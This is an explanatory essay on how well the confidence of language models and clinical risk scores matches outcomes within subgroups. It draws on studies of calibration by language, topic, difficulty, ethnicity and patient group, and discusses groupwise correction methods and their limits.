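Predictions in the first row are overconfident by about 26 points, and those in the second are underconfident by about 14. The errors nearly cancel because the second row has more answers. Both gaps are about three times their standard errors. But this example is one of a very large number of possible combinations of topic, confidence and reasoning, so chance may have exaggerated the gaps somewhat.

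The overall results don't depend on that example. These are the Brier scores on test questions:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| By stated confidence only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
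| Fall from adding reasoning to topic | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Most of the total improvement came from the simplest correction, which ignores groups. Grouping predictions by reasoning as well as topic then improved the score on every question set. Part of this gain doesn't require a second language model. Fedorova and colleagues also formed groups using only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words such as "perhaps" and "however", and adding these groups still improved on topics alone in all four sets.

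The reasoning also doesn't have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as it differs, on average, between answers that are more likely to be correct and answers that are less likely to be.

### Who gained from the lower score

A lower Brier score didn't always help the topic with the worst calibration. Fedorova and colleagues measured each topic's average squared calibration error, so 0.09 corresponds to a typical error of 30 points:

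| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By stated confidence only | 0.061 | 0.133 | 0.084 | 0.436 |
| By topic | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

Correcting predictions by topic reduced the typical error in the worst topic from 66 points to 30 on PopQA, a set of factual questions of which the model got only 21% right. Adding reasoning groups then made almost no difference to that error on PopQA and MMLU. The error was somewhat lower on MMLU-Pro and higher on TriviaQA, but all these changes are within the margins of uncertainty.

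Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because the smallest topics evaluated on PopQA have about 40 test answers, spread over several levels of confidence. Still, the 4.5% fall in the overall score doesn't show that answers on the worst topic became better calibrated.

### Why more groups do not always help

Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that always make the most valuable correction available, an extra group can improve the final score only if it meets one of two conditions. Either the group must at some point offer a better correction than any existing group, or it must still be miscalibrated after the corrections to the existing groups are finished.

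Even then, adding it can make the result worse. They give an example with three equally common kinds of question, here called A, B and C. At first, the only group to correct is A and B together, and the algorithm uses the squared-error tolerance that is looser for smaller groups, with α = 0.2. Then they add a second group, containing all questions:

| | Accuracy | Original confidence | Corrected with A and B as the only group | Corrected with "all questions" added |
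|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Brier score | – | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

With one group, the algorithm corrects A and B separately, because their stated confidence differs. It can't correct C, which belongs to no group. With the second group, the first step that helps most is to raise the stated confidence on all questions at 20%, which are A and C, to their average accuracy of 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.24, compared with 0.21 for correcting A alone.

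But now A and B have the same stated confidence, and every group that contains one also contains the other, so no later correction can separate them. The remaining errors are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. It could have reached the right confidence for all three kinds of question by correcting A, then C, then B, but an algorithm that always makes the most valuable correction doesn't take that order.

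The example depends on a loose tolerance and on groups that don't separate A from B. A group containing only A would solve the problem. With real data, however, a longer list of groups gives the algorithm more chances to treat noise as an error.

### Corrections learned on the wrong questions

The effect of any correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one set of questions and tested them on another. On MMLU, where the model got 83% of answers right, its uncorrected confidence had a Brier score of 0.233. A correction by topic fitted on PopQA, where accuracy was 21%, worsened the score to 0.432. Correcting by both topic and reasoning group gave 0.269, and correcting by reasoning group alone gave 0.240, still slightly worse than no correction.

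Adding reasoning to topics gave a better score in all twelve combinations of different question sets, probably because signs of doubt carry over to new subjects more easily than topics do. The combined correction also beat the uncorrected confidence in all but one combination, the move from PopQA to MMLU. A developer who fits corrections on exam questions should therefore check them on questions from real users before relying on them.

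## Language models' confidence within groups of questions

Researchers have measured how well language models' confidence, before any groupwise correction, matches their accuracy within groups of questions defined by features such as language, subject or difficulty. The errors are often large, and models can be overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

### Groups by language

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their test sets was MMMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that human translators had put into 14 languages besides English. They took the probability a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. These are the average calibration errors (ECE):

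| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English and was generally underconfident in other languages. Aya, whose developers prioritized covering many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. If 90% of LLaMA3's questions were in English, its average error weighted by language would be about 6.5%, which is a very poor guide to the error that users of other languages get.

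The gap between English and other languages seems to depend on training. Qwen2.5 was trained on text in 29 languages, and its error was 5.5 points higher outside English. Its successor, Qwen3, was trained on 119 languages, and the gap shrank to 1.6 points. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not be the only reason.

Zhou and colleagues also report that, on a second test set with 122 languages, LLaMA3 had better Brier scores in languages with more text on the web. The Brier score also gets worse when a model knows less, so this result is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's ECE was almost the same for languages with little text (23.0%) as for those with a lot (21.7%). It differed more by script, at 16.3% for languages in the Latin alphabet and 27.4% for the rest.

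LLaMA3's lowest calibration error outside English was in Yoruba, at 8.2%, but it got only 27% of those questions right, little better than guessing among four options. A Yoruba speaker would have a fairly well-calibrated model that can answer almost none of the questions except by chance. In Chinese, the error was 41.9% and the accuracy 23.1%. Underconfidence can't produce an error larger than the accuracy, because confidence can't go below zero. So LLaMA3 must have been overconfident on many of the Chinese questions, unless the figure is a mistake.

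A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA3, and its confidence normally comes from the last one, which is part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues calculated the probability each earlier layer would give the model's final answer. Calibration in English kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, perhaps because training adapts the last layers to producing English. Their most specific correction therefore chooses which layers to use separately for each language. This is practical because a question's language is easy to identify, unlike membership in most other groups.

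### The same answers can look overconfident or underconfident

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two models, Qwen and Jais, were overconfident about medical questions in both languages, the opposite of LLaMA3's error. Jais had an average confidence of about 61% in each language but was less accurate in Arabic, so it was more overconfident there. However, the Arabic questions were not translations of the English ones and may have been harder.

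Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, removed most of the calibration error. Afterwards, 98% of Jais's Arabic answers had a confidence of roughly 27% to 35%, close to chance. This low confidence reflects the model's accuracy, but it hardly helps an Arabic-speaking doctor decide which answers to trust.

One study may have found underconfidence and the other overconfidence because they used different models and questions, or because the researchers obtained the probabilities differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers that five open models had given on four question sets and calculated the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 15% after the question alone, below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question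 set. It was 73% after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, above the accuracy in all 20. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, were the same both times.

Calling a model "underconfident in Arabic" is therefore risky without saying how its confidence was measured. Comparing groups measured in the same way is safer. Zhou and colleagues found that languages other than English were at a disadvantage under several ways of scoring multiple-choice answers, and also when models wrote their answers out. I would therefore trust the gap between languages more than a claim that a model is over- or underconfident in one of them.

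### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to state its confidence as a number. Averaged over all question sets, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

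Those nine points of overconfidence depend heavily on which questions were in the test. All the models except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, of which they got only 59% right. With more trivia and fewer puzzles, the same models would have looked better calibrated, or even underconfident.

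Grouping questions by difficulty is misleading if "hard" means that the model got the question wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated model will then be overconfident on the hard questions. Nobody could pick out this group in advance, which is also true of the groups that made calibration in every group impossible.

Michael and colleagues avoid this problem with a test called LifeEval. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability, so the difficulty is known before any model answers. With a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated probability averaged 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%.

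Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that when a task gets harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does.

Michael and colleagues measure this with a slope, which is how much overconfidence grows as the best achievable score falls. A slope of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means roughly that it doesn't adjust at all. The assistant in the running example, which states 90% for everything, would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996. The five models that reason at length before answering did much better, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.73 for the other six.

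On LifeEval, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and an average score of 54.2%. These nearly matched because its underconfidence on easy tasks cancelled out its overconfidence on hard ones. Its slope of 0.19 means that its overconfidence would differ by about 15 points between tasks whose achievable scores differ by 80 points.

LifeEval is a narrow test, and some models may have seen the life tables during training, but it still gives some reason to worry about rare groups. If questions on a rare topic are harder than most, and the model's confidence doesn't drop enough, the people who ask them will get overconfident answers even if the model's confidence is right on average.

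Models can also be underconfident on questions that ought to be among the hardest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, on several types of question. Nearly all were well calibrated in mathematics. The largest errors came from questions meant to be unknowable, where models typically stated 25% confidence, the value for a pure guess, but were right far more often.

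The two results would be compatible if models can lower their confidence when a question is visibly unanswerable, but not when it looks like any other question. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *When Confidence Fails*. They replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "insufficient information". The questions still looked ordinary, but this was now the only right answer, and some of the five models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence. On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, and it was the only one of the five that was fairly well calibrated.

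The most accurate model in *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored almost as well, 0.105, with only 70.5% right. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, this person must have been very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these results may not apply to them.

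### Nine trials in an ambiguous medical case

An overall figure can even have the opposite sign from the figure for the cases that matter. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), Nazzal wrote 45 descriptions of invented patients whose memory problems pointed to Alzheimer's disease or to depression. The evidence varied in strength (strong, moderate or evenly balanced) and in quality (clear, conflicting or incomplete). He gave each description to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with three versions of the prompt.

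On the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of about 78%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. The exception was patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's mixed with signs of depression. For these patients, the model was right 44.4% of the time at 72.8% confidence, so it was overconfident by 28 points.

But 44.4% is only four right answers out of nine, from three patients with three prompts each. Even if all nine trials were independent, a model that is right 73% of the time would get four or fewer right in about 7% of such tests. Nazzal also singled out this condition after seeing the results for twelve conditions. The 28-point gap is therefore a reason to test many more patients like these, but very weak evidence of how large the error is.

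Two other findings make the weakness more believable. Across all the trials, missing information lowered the model's confidence by about five points, but conflicting information hardly changed it. In all seven of its errors, the model mistook moderate evidence of Alzheimer's for depression. If that pattern is real, the patients harmed would be those whose dementia is missed.

The newer GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same trials. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by about 21 points. Nazzal concludes that stronger models need a harder test.

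### Thresholds for medical exams and specialties

Hospitals could also use confidence to decide when a system should answer and when it should pass a question to a doctor. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that asks a model the same question eight times and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. With Qwen3-8B, unanimity meant very different things on different exams:

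| Question set | Questions with eight identical answers at once | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

A doctor who learned from MedQA questions that a unanimous answer is right 87% of the time would be badly misled on expert-level questions.

Wang and colleagues therefore use a different score for unanimous answers, based on whether the eight explanations support one another and whether the model keeps its answer when shown evidence against it. They then look for a threshold on this score that limits, with 95% confidence, the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answers. On MedQA, with a limit of 15%, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

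When they pooled MedQA with the medical part of MMLU-Pro, no threshold passed the test at any limit. They attribute this to the two sets' different error rates, but that explanation seems incomplete. The error rate of the pooled questions must lie between 13.4% and 17.7%, so even a system that answered every question would be below 20%, the loosest limit they tried elsewhere. There may have been too few questions to confirm this, or the same score may correspond to different accuracy in the two sets. In either case, their method needs separate data for each kind of question, and there may never be enough for a rare kind.

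A threshold that works for a whole exam can also fail for one specialty. With the 15% limit on MedQA, 4.0% of the answers in endocrinology were wrong, compared with 19.1% in emergency medicine. But the set had only 42 unanimous emergency questions, and the system would answer about 24 of them, so the difference between 15% and 19.1% is about one wrong answer. Emergency medicine was also the worst of eleven specialties, and the worst of that many small groups could exceed the limit by chance. Emergency questions may still be harder, since a first impression can mislead all eight attempts in the same way.

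### Grouping loss

In all these studies someone named the groups first. A model can also have opposite errors in groups that nobody has thought of, and the idea of grouping loss gives a way to say how much is hidden. Let S be the stated confidence, C the accuracy among all answers with that stated confidence, Q the true probability that a particular answer is right, and Y the outcome. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

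$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

An ordinary reliability diagram can show only the calibration loss. If we take the assistant's accuracy on each topic in the running example as the true probability, its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.0049 and its irreducible loss is 0.0851.

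Grouping loss can be much larger than that. *Beyond calibration* gives the example of patients who all receive a 60% risk of cancer, though some certainly have it and the others have a 20% risk. The average risk is 60% only if the two kinds of patient are equally common. The estimate is then 40 points off for each patient, and the grouping loss is 0.16.

We can't measure grouping loss directly because we can't observe Q, but we can estimate a lower bound. We split the answers with the same stated confidence into regions and measure how much accuracy varies between them. If answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 60% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, the grouping loss is at least 0.1², or 0.01. It may be larger, because accuracy can also vary within each half.

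How much this reveals depends on how the questions are split. Splitting the assistant's questions by topic would reveal the whole 0.0049, while splitting them by whether they contain an even number of letters would reveal almost nothing. The choice of groups therefore still matters, but the problem is milder because a bad choice now only makes the bound too low.

### Learning a map of the errors

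Kobalczyk and van der Schaar let a computer choose the regions by learning a map of the errors, in five steps:

1. For each question in a training set, record the language model's internal representation of it, the model's confidence, and whether the answer was right.
2. Train a second, small network that turns each representation into a position on the map.
3. For each question, average the signed errors of the questions around it, giving more weight to closer ones.
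4. Adjust the small network so that the squares of these local averages become as large as possible.
5. Place new questions on the map. Where the local average is above five points, count them as part of the overconfident region, and where it is below minus five points, as part of the underconfident one.

In symbols, the local error at a question x is

$$\hat e(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

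where p_i and y_i are again the stated probability and the outcome, here for training question i, and the weight K is 1 for questions at the same position and near 0 for distant ones.

Squaring the averages in step 4 rewards the network for separating questions with opposite errors. If the map mixed all of the assistant's questions together, every local average would be zero. If it separated the drug questions from the rest, the average square would be 0.02 × 0.49² + 0.98 × 0.01² = 0.0049, which equals the grouping loss. In general, with enough data, the average square cannot exceed the sum of the calibration loss and the grouping loss. The method can therefore be seen as a search for the split that reveals as much of that sum as possible.

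The penalty applies to any question whose neighbours have a total weight below 20, and it keeps the network from giving every question its own place on the map.

### What the map found in twelve models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. These were base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. The datasets were three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA) and HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, the model has to predict which reply a person preferred.

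They built each map from 80% of a dataset, used another 10% to choose settings, and measured calibration on the rest. The worse region's error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairings. These regions are usually far from rare, though the average size they report, 41% of the test cases, may be too high. The sizes they list for the same 18 pairings average about 26% and range from 0.7% to 48%.

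A gap of this kind can arise without opposite errors cancelling. Suppose a model is calibrated up to 70% confidence and overconfident above that. Its high-confidence answers will form a region with a larger error than average, but an ordinary reliability diagram would also show the problem. Seven of the 18 pairings use preference data, which raise a similar difficulty. On these data, "overconfident" means too favourable to the reply that came first, and the order was random. A model that is too sure of its preferences would therefore look overconfident when it favours the first reply and underconfident when it favours the second.

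A comparison with isotonic regression, which corrects confidence without using the question, is better evidence. That method improved calibration overall, but it was less reliable inside the regions and often worsened the calibration of answers that were already well calibrated. Adjusting confidence by the local error on the map reduced the error in both regions and left the well-calibrated answers about as well calibrated as before. So at least some of the errors depend on the question as well as on the confidence.

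Chance can explain part of the gaps. The researchers repeated the procedure for six pairings after shuffling the outcomes, which destroys any real pattern. In three of the six, the gap nearly disappeared. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data it was still 0.063, compared with 0.135 for the real outcomes. Noise alone can therefore sometimes produce a gap of 0.06, and the researchers did not run this check on the other 42 pairings. The maps were fairly stable. When the researchers retrained them from different random starting points, the local errors had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98.

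### Who is in a hidden region

For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, each region contained a mixture of subjects, so an evaluator could not cover the regions just by adding familiar topics to a list. Similarly, Fedorova and colleagues found opposite errors within a single topic when they grouped answers by the model's reasoning. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a region worse than average in 80% of pairings with the learned map, but in only 58% when they averaged errors over questions that were close in meaning, as measured by the language model's own representation.

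The map therefore shows that a group of questions has a problem, but someone would have to read the questions and guess what they have in common. The map also doesn't show who asks them, because exam questions come with no information about users. A hospital could learn from such a map that its assistant is overconfident on a third of its questions and still not know which patients to warn.

The results also may not fully apply to the chatbots people use. The researchers chose base models partly because their confidence varies more, which makes patterns easier to see. Chatbots get further training, which often makes calibration worse. In several model families, the local errors varied more in the larger models. If that trend continued, overall figures would become less informative as models grew, but a trend among models of up to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger ones.

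The method has a more basic limit with rare groups. Each group adds to the quantity that the network maximises only in proportion to its share of the questions, so separating a small group increases that quantity very little. The penalty on small neighbourhoods makes this worse. Training compares questions in batches of 1,024, so a group with a 2% share has about 20 members in each batch. Even if all 20 had the same position on the map, they would only just reach the minimum weight of 20. A group with a 0.5% share would have about five members and would incur the penalty whenever the network separated it.

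The smallest of the 18 worst regions was for a Gemma model on MMLU-Pro. It held 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight, which is fewer than Nazzal's nine trials.

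## Medical and legal scores checked by group

Hospital records list each patient's age, sex, illnesses and outcome, whereas exam questions don't show who would receive a system's wrong answers. Researchers have used hospital records to check risk scores group by group, including scores that doctors already use.

### Two risk scores in Israel

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) checked two well-known formulas on Israeli patients. The Pooled Cohort Equations, developed in the United States, estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. The heart-risk data covered 1,021,041 patients and the fracture data 1,116,324.

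Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly in many groups. Barda and colleagues defined the groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They then applied an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm.

Their main measure was a ratio that compares predicted with actual events and equals 1 when the two match. Preliminary results that the team presented in 2019 give an idea of the errors:

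| Score | All patients, before | Lowest fifth of groups, before | Highest fifth of groups, before | Lowest fifth, after | Highest fifth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | 1.01 | below 0.81 | above 1.49 | below 0.97 | above 1.07 |
| Fracture risk | 0.99 | below 0.87 | above 1.25 | below 0.95 | above 1.03 |

Before the correction, predicted and actual heart events differed by about a fifth or more in 40% of the groups, and by a third or more in 20%. The overall figure of 1.01 did not show these differences.

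In the published results, the correction reduced the variance of the ratio across groups by 98.8% for heart risk and 94.3% for fractures. Variance squares the deviations, so these figures overstate the improvement. The typical deviation fell by about 89% and 76%, which is still a large reduction. In the preliminary results, the corrected scores also ranked patients by risk at least as well as before.

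In their review, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) add that Barda and colleagues tested the corrected scores on the 30% of patients left out of the algorithm's training data. These patients came from the same health organisation, Clalit, as the rest, so the result is good evidence that groupwise correction works for new patients of the same kind, at least for groups on the list. But the ratio compares only totals, so a group's predicted risks could still be too high for its healthier members and too low for the others.

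The list also contained only demographic groups. *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* shows why illness matters too.

In a 2022 paper, the Pooled Cohort Equations were miscalibrated for people with and without chronic kidney disease, and for people with and without rheumatoid arthritis. Adding the two illnesses to the model improved calibration most for the small groups of people who had them.

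The benefit for patients was modest. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, the reported gains in net benefit are 0.0027 for kidney patients and 0.0039 for arthritis patients. That is equivalent to correctly treating about three and four more people per 1,000, respectively, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. The paper gives 27 and 39 per 1,000, which seems to be ten times too high by mistake.

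### The same heart score in Singapore

Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, tested whether a correction fitted to one set of people also works for another. They adjusted the Pooled Cohort Equations separately for men and women of Singapore's three main ethnic groups, using 6,900 people. In that cohort, the adjusted score predicted 43 events among Chinese women, and 42 occurred. They then applied it to a second cohort of 8,385 people:

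| Group in the second cohort | Predicted events | Actual events | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 163 | 125 | 30% too high |
| Chinese women | 75 | 50 | 49% too high |
| Malay men | 239 | 233 | 3% too high |
| Malay women | 112 | 151 | 26% too low |
| Indian men | 202 | 208 | 3% too low |
| Indian women | 115 | 110 | 5% too high |
| Everyone | 906 | 880 | 3% too high |

If these errors were proportional at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 7% for a Chinese woman and 13.5% for a Malay woman. A doctor who treats patients above 10% would give some Chinese women drugs they don't need and leave some Malay women untreated.

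The overall error is small partly because of who was in the cohort. The organisers recruited more Malays and Indians than a random sample would contain, so that each ethnic group had enough members. The score overpredicted events among Chinese participants by 36%, so with a larger share of them, the predicted total would also have been clearly too high.

The second cohort had an average age of 58, compared with 45 in the first, and had more diabetes and high blood pressure. These differences may explain why a correction by sex and ethnicity no longer fitted. Even so, the adjusted score did better than the original score in the second cohort.

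A rival score, SCORE2 Asia–Pacific, used one adjustment for all low-risk countries in the region, including Singapore. In the three lowest-risk fifths of Chinese participants, its average predictions were more than twice the observed risk. Its predictions for Malays were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Lim and colleagues suggest that adjusting by region instead of ethnicity may explain its poorer calibration.

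Corrections sometimes hold up better than this. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected group averages in one population and tested the result in others. One experiment changed the place and period, and the other simulated the effect of migration. The correction still reduced the groups' mean error by an average of 71.8%. Together with the Singapore results, this suggests that a groupwise correction usually remains useful when the population changes but has to be checked again for each group.

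### Separate and combined groups in emergency care

A hospital that corrects its scores by sex and by ethnicity may still get them wrong for combinations of the two. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* measured the size of this problem at two Boston hospitals. The models predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using data from 160,016 visits to a general hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital.

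The researchers compared uncorrected models with two corrected versions. One corrected each ethnic group and each gender separately, and the other corrected every combination, such as Asian men. These are the average calibration errors across the combined groups, in percentage points:

| Hospital | No correction | Separate groups | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
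| Children's | 11.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

At the general hospital, correcting for combined groups instead of separate ones doubled the improvement. The error fell from 9.1 to 6.2 points for Asian men and from 10.2 to 8.9 for black women. At the children's hospital, correcting for separate groups achieved most of the gain. The corrections hardly changed how well the scores distinguished patients who would be admitted from those who would not.

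The remaining errors are surprisingly large, given that the researchers set the algorithm's tolerance to one point. But that tolerance applied to the half of the data used for fitting, and they measured these errors on the other half. Chance could explain much of the error in tiny groups. It can't explain most of the 8.9-point error for black women, since black patients made almost 42,000 of the visits.

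These measurements also leave out the sign of the error, so they don't show whether black women's predicted chances of admission were too high or too low. The sign matters if a hospital starts preparing beds for patients with high scores, because members of a group whose scores are too low will wait longer.

### Suicide risk among veterans who seldom seek care

Suicide is hard to predict because it is rare. Dhaubhadel, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, had records of 2,812 suicides over two years, or about one per 1,500 veterans. They built one model for suicide alone and another for suicide, attempted suicide or overdose, a combined outcome that was nearly nine times as common.

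They checked calibration separately for veterans who had used light, medium and heavy amounts of care, judged from the diagnoses on record. Predictions for medium and heavy users were almost perfectly calibrated. For light users with a predicted risk of 30%, the actual rate was about ten percentage points higher. These rates must refer to the combined outcome, because even among the 0.1% of veterans with the highest predicted suicide risk, only about 1% died by suicide.

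The ten-point gap is only about five points among all veterans. The researchers had randomly removed three-quarters of the veterans who had no event, which raised every rate. With those veterans included, the predicted 30% becomes about 10%, and the actual 40% becomes about 14%. The model therefore predicted nearly a third fewer events in this band than occurred.

A simpler model, trained on earlier data, had underestimated the combined risk for veterans who used little health care in general and overestimated it for those who used a lot. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest that the model counted several signs of the same problem as if each were new evidence. A veteran with many medical records would then get a high score, while one who avoided doctors would not.

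This matters for programmes that contact the patients with the highest scores, such as the one the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs for the top 0.1% at each medical centre. In the study, the top 0.1% by predicted suicide risk included about 3,300 veterans and accounted for 29 of the 2,812 suicides. Better calibration for light users could change who is on such a list, but almost all suicides would still occur among people outside it.

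### Who falls below the minimum size

Reichenbach left open how many cases make a statistic reliable, but researchers who correct scores have to choose a minimum group size. According to Tseng and colleagues, Barda and colleagues required at least 5,000 people per group, about 0.5% of their patients. The emergency study set its minimum at 0.1% of its sample, which is 160 visits at the general hospital but only 22 at the children's hospital.

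A minimum share guarantees little precision in a small dataset. About 16% of visits to the children's hospital led to admission. With 22 visits, the standard error of that rate is about eight percentage points, as large as the average error that remained after correction.

Even this low minimum excludes some patients. Native American children made 28 visits to the children's hospital, so splitting them by sex leaves at least one group with 14 visits or fewer, which is below the minimum. Native American men at the general hospital only just met it. Combined correction reduced their error from 11.9 to 9.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 15.9).

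The right minimum group size also depends on how common the outcome is. A group of 5,000 veterans would have only three or four expected suicides in two years, far too few to check a score. It would need about 150,000 veterans to have 100 expected suicides. So a fixed minimum of 5,000 can be higher than necessary for hospital admissions and much too low for suicide.

People left out of a narrow group may still benefit when scores are corrected for a wider group that includes them, but those corrections will mostly reflect other people's outcomes. Privacy rules can also hide small groups. For example, the veterans' department doesn't allow researchers to publish patient counts below 11.

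Some groups are large enough but have unreliable data. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes a model built early in the pandemic, when its developers had no individual records of COVID-19 deaths to learn from. They first modeled the risk of severe respiratory infection, then used multicalibration to match the predictions to published COVID-19 death rates by age and sex. They had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but dropped those groups because of doubts about the quality of the Chinese data.

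### Forty-one deaths after a stroke

A small sample can suggest, but not establish, that a score treats two groups differently. In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, Ryder, Badarny and colleagues (2026) studied 499 stroke patients at a hospital in northern Israel. Their model, fitted to 487 of them, predicted deaths in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation. It did not use the patient's population group.

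| Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual divided by predicted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 25.4 | 31 | 1.22 | 0.86 to 1.73 |
| Arab | 15.6 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.35 to 1.19 |

Both intervals include 1, so neither group's result alone rules out good calibration. But the two errors are linked, because Ryder and colleagues fitted the model to these same patients, which makes the predicted deaths add up to the actual total of 41. If the model predicts 5.6 too few deaths in one group, it must predict 5.6 too many in the other.

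The better test compares the groups directly. At the same predicted risk, the odds of death were about twice as high for Jewish patients as for Arab patients, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the deaths among Jewish patients had occurred among Arab patients instead, the p-value would probably have been above the threshold.

Raising every Jewish patient's score on this evidence would be premature. Among patients with very high levels of the inflammation marker, none of the 15 Jewish patients died, compared with 4 of the 17 Arab patients. Raising the whole group's scores would move the predictions for those 15 people in the wrong direction, although 15 people are too few to show that the pattern is real. Ryder and colleagues call for the study to be repeated with Israel's national stroke registry.

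### Recalibrating without asking why

If a larger study confirmed the difference, researchers could adjust the predictions to match the outcomes. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that researchers should first find out why the predictions are wrong.

They imagine a model, developed at hospital A, that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. It is miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. Hospital B can recalibrate the model for its own patients, but if hospital A's practice is more common, the original model will work better in most other places. And if hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's practice, the recalibrated model will soon be the worse choice even at hospital B.

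In one real case, a prostate cancer model underestimated risk because doctors had changed from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to twelve, and pathologists had begun to classify more cancers as high-grade. Anyone who knew this could predict where else the model would fail, without collecting new data in every hospital.

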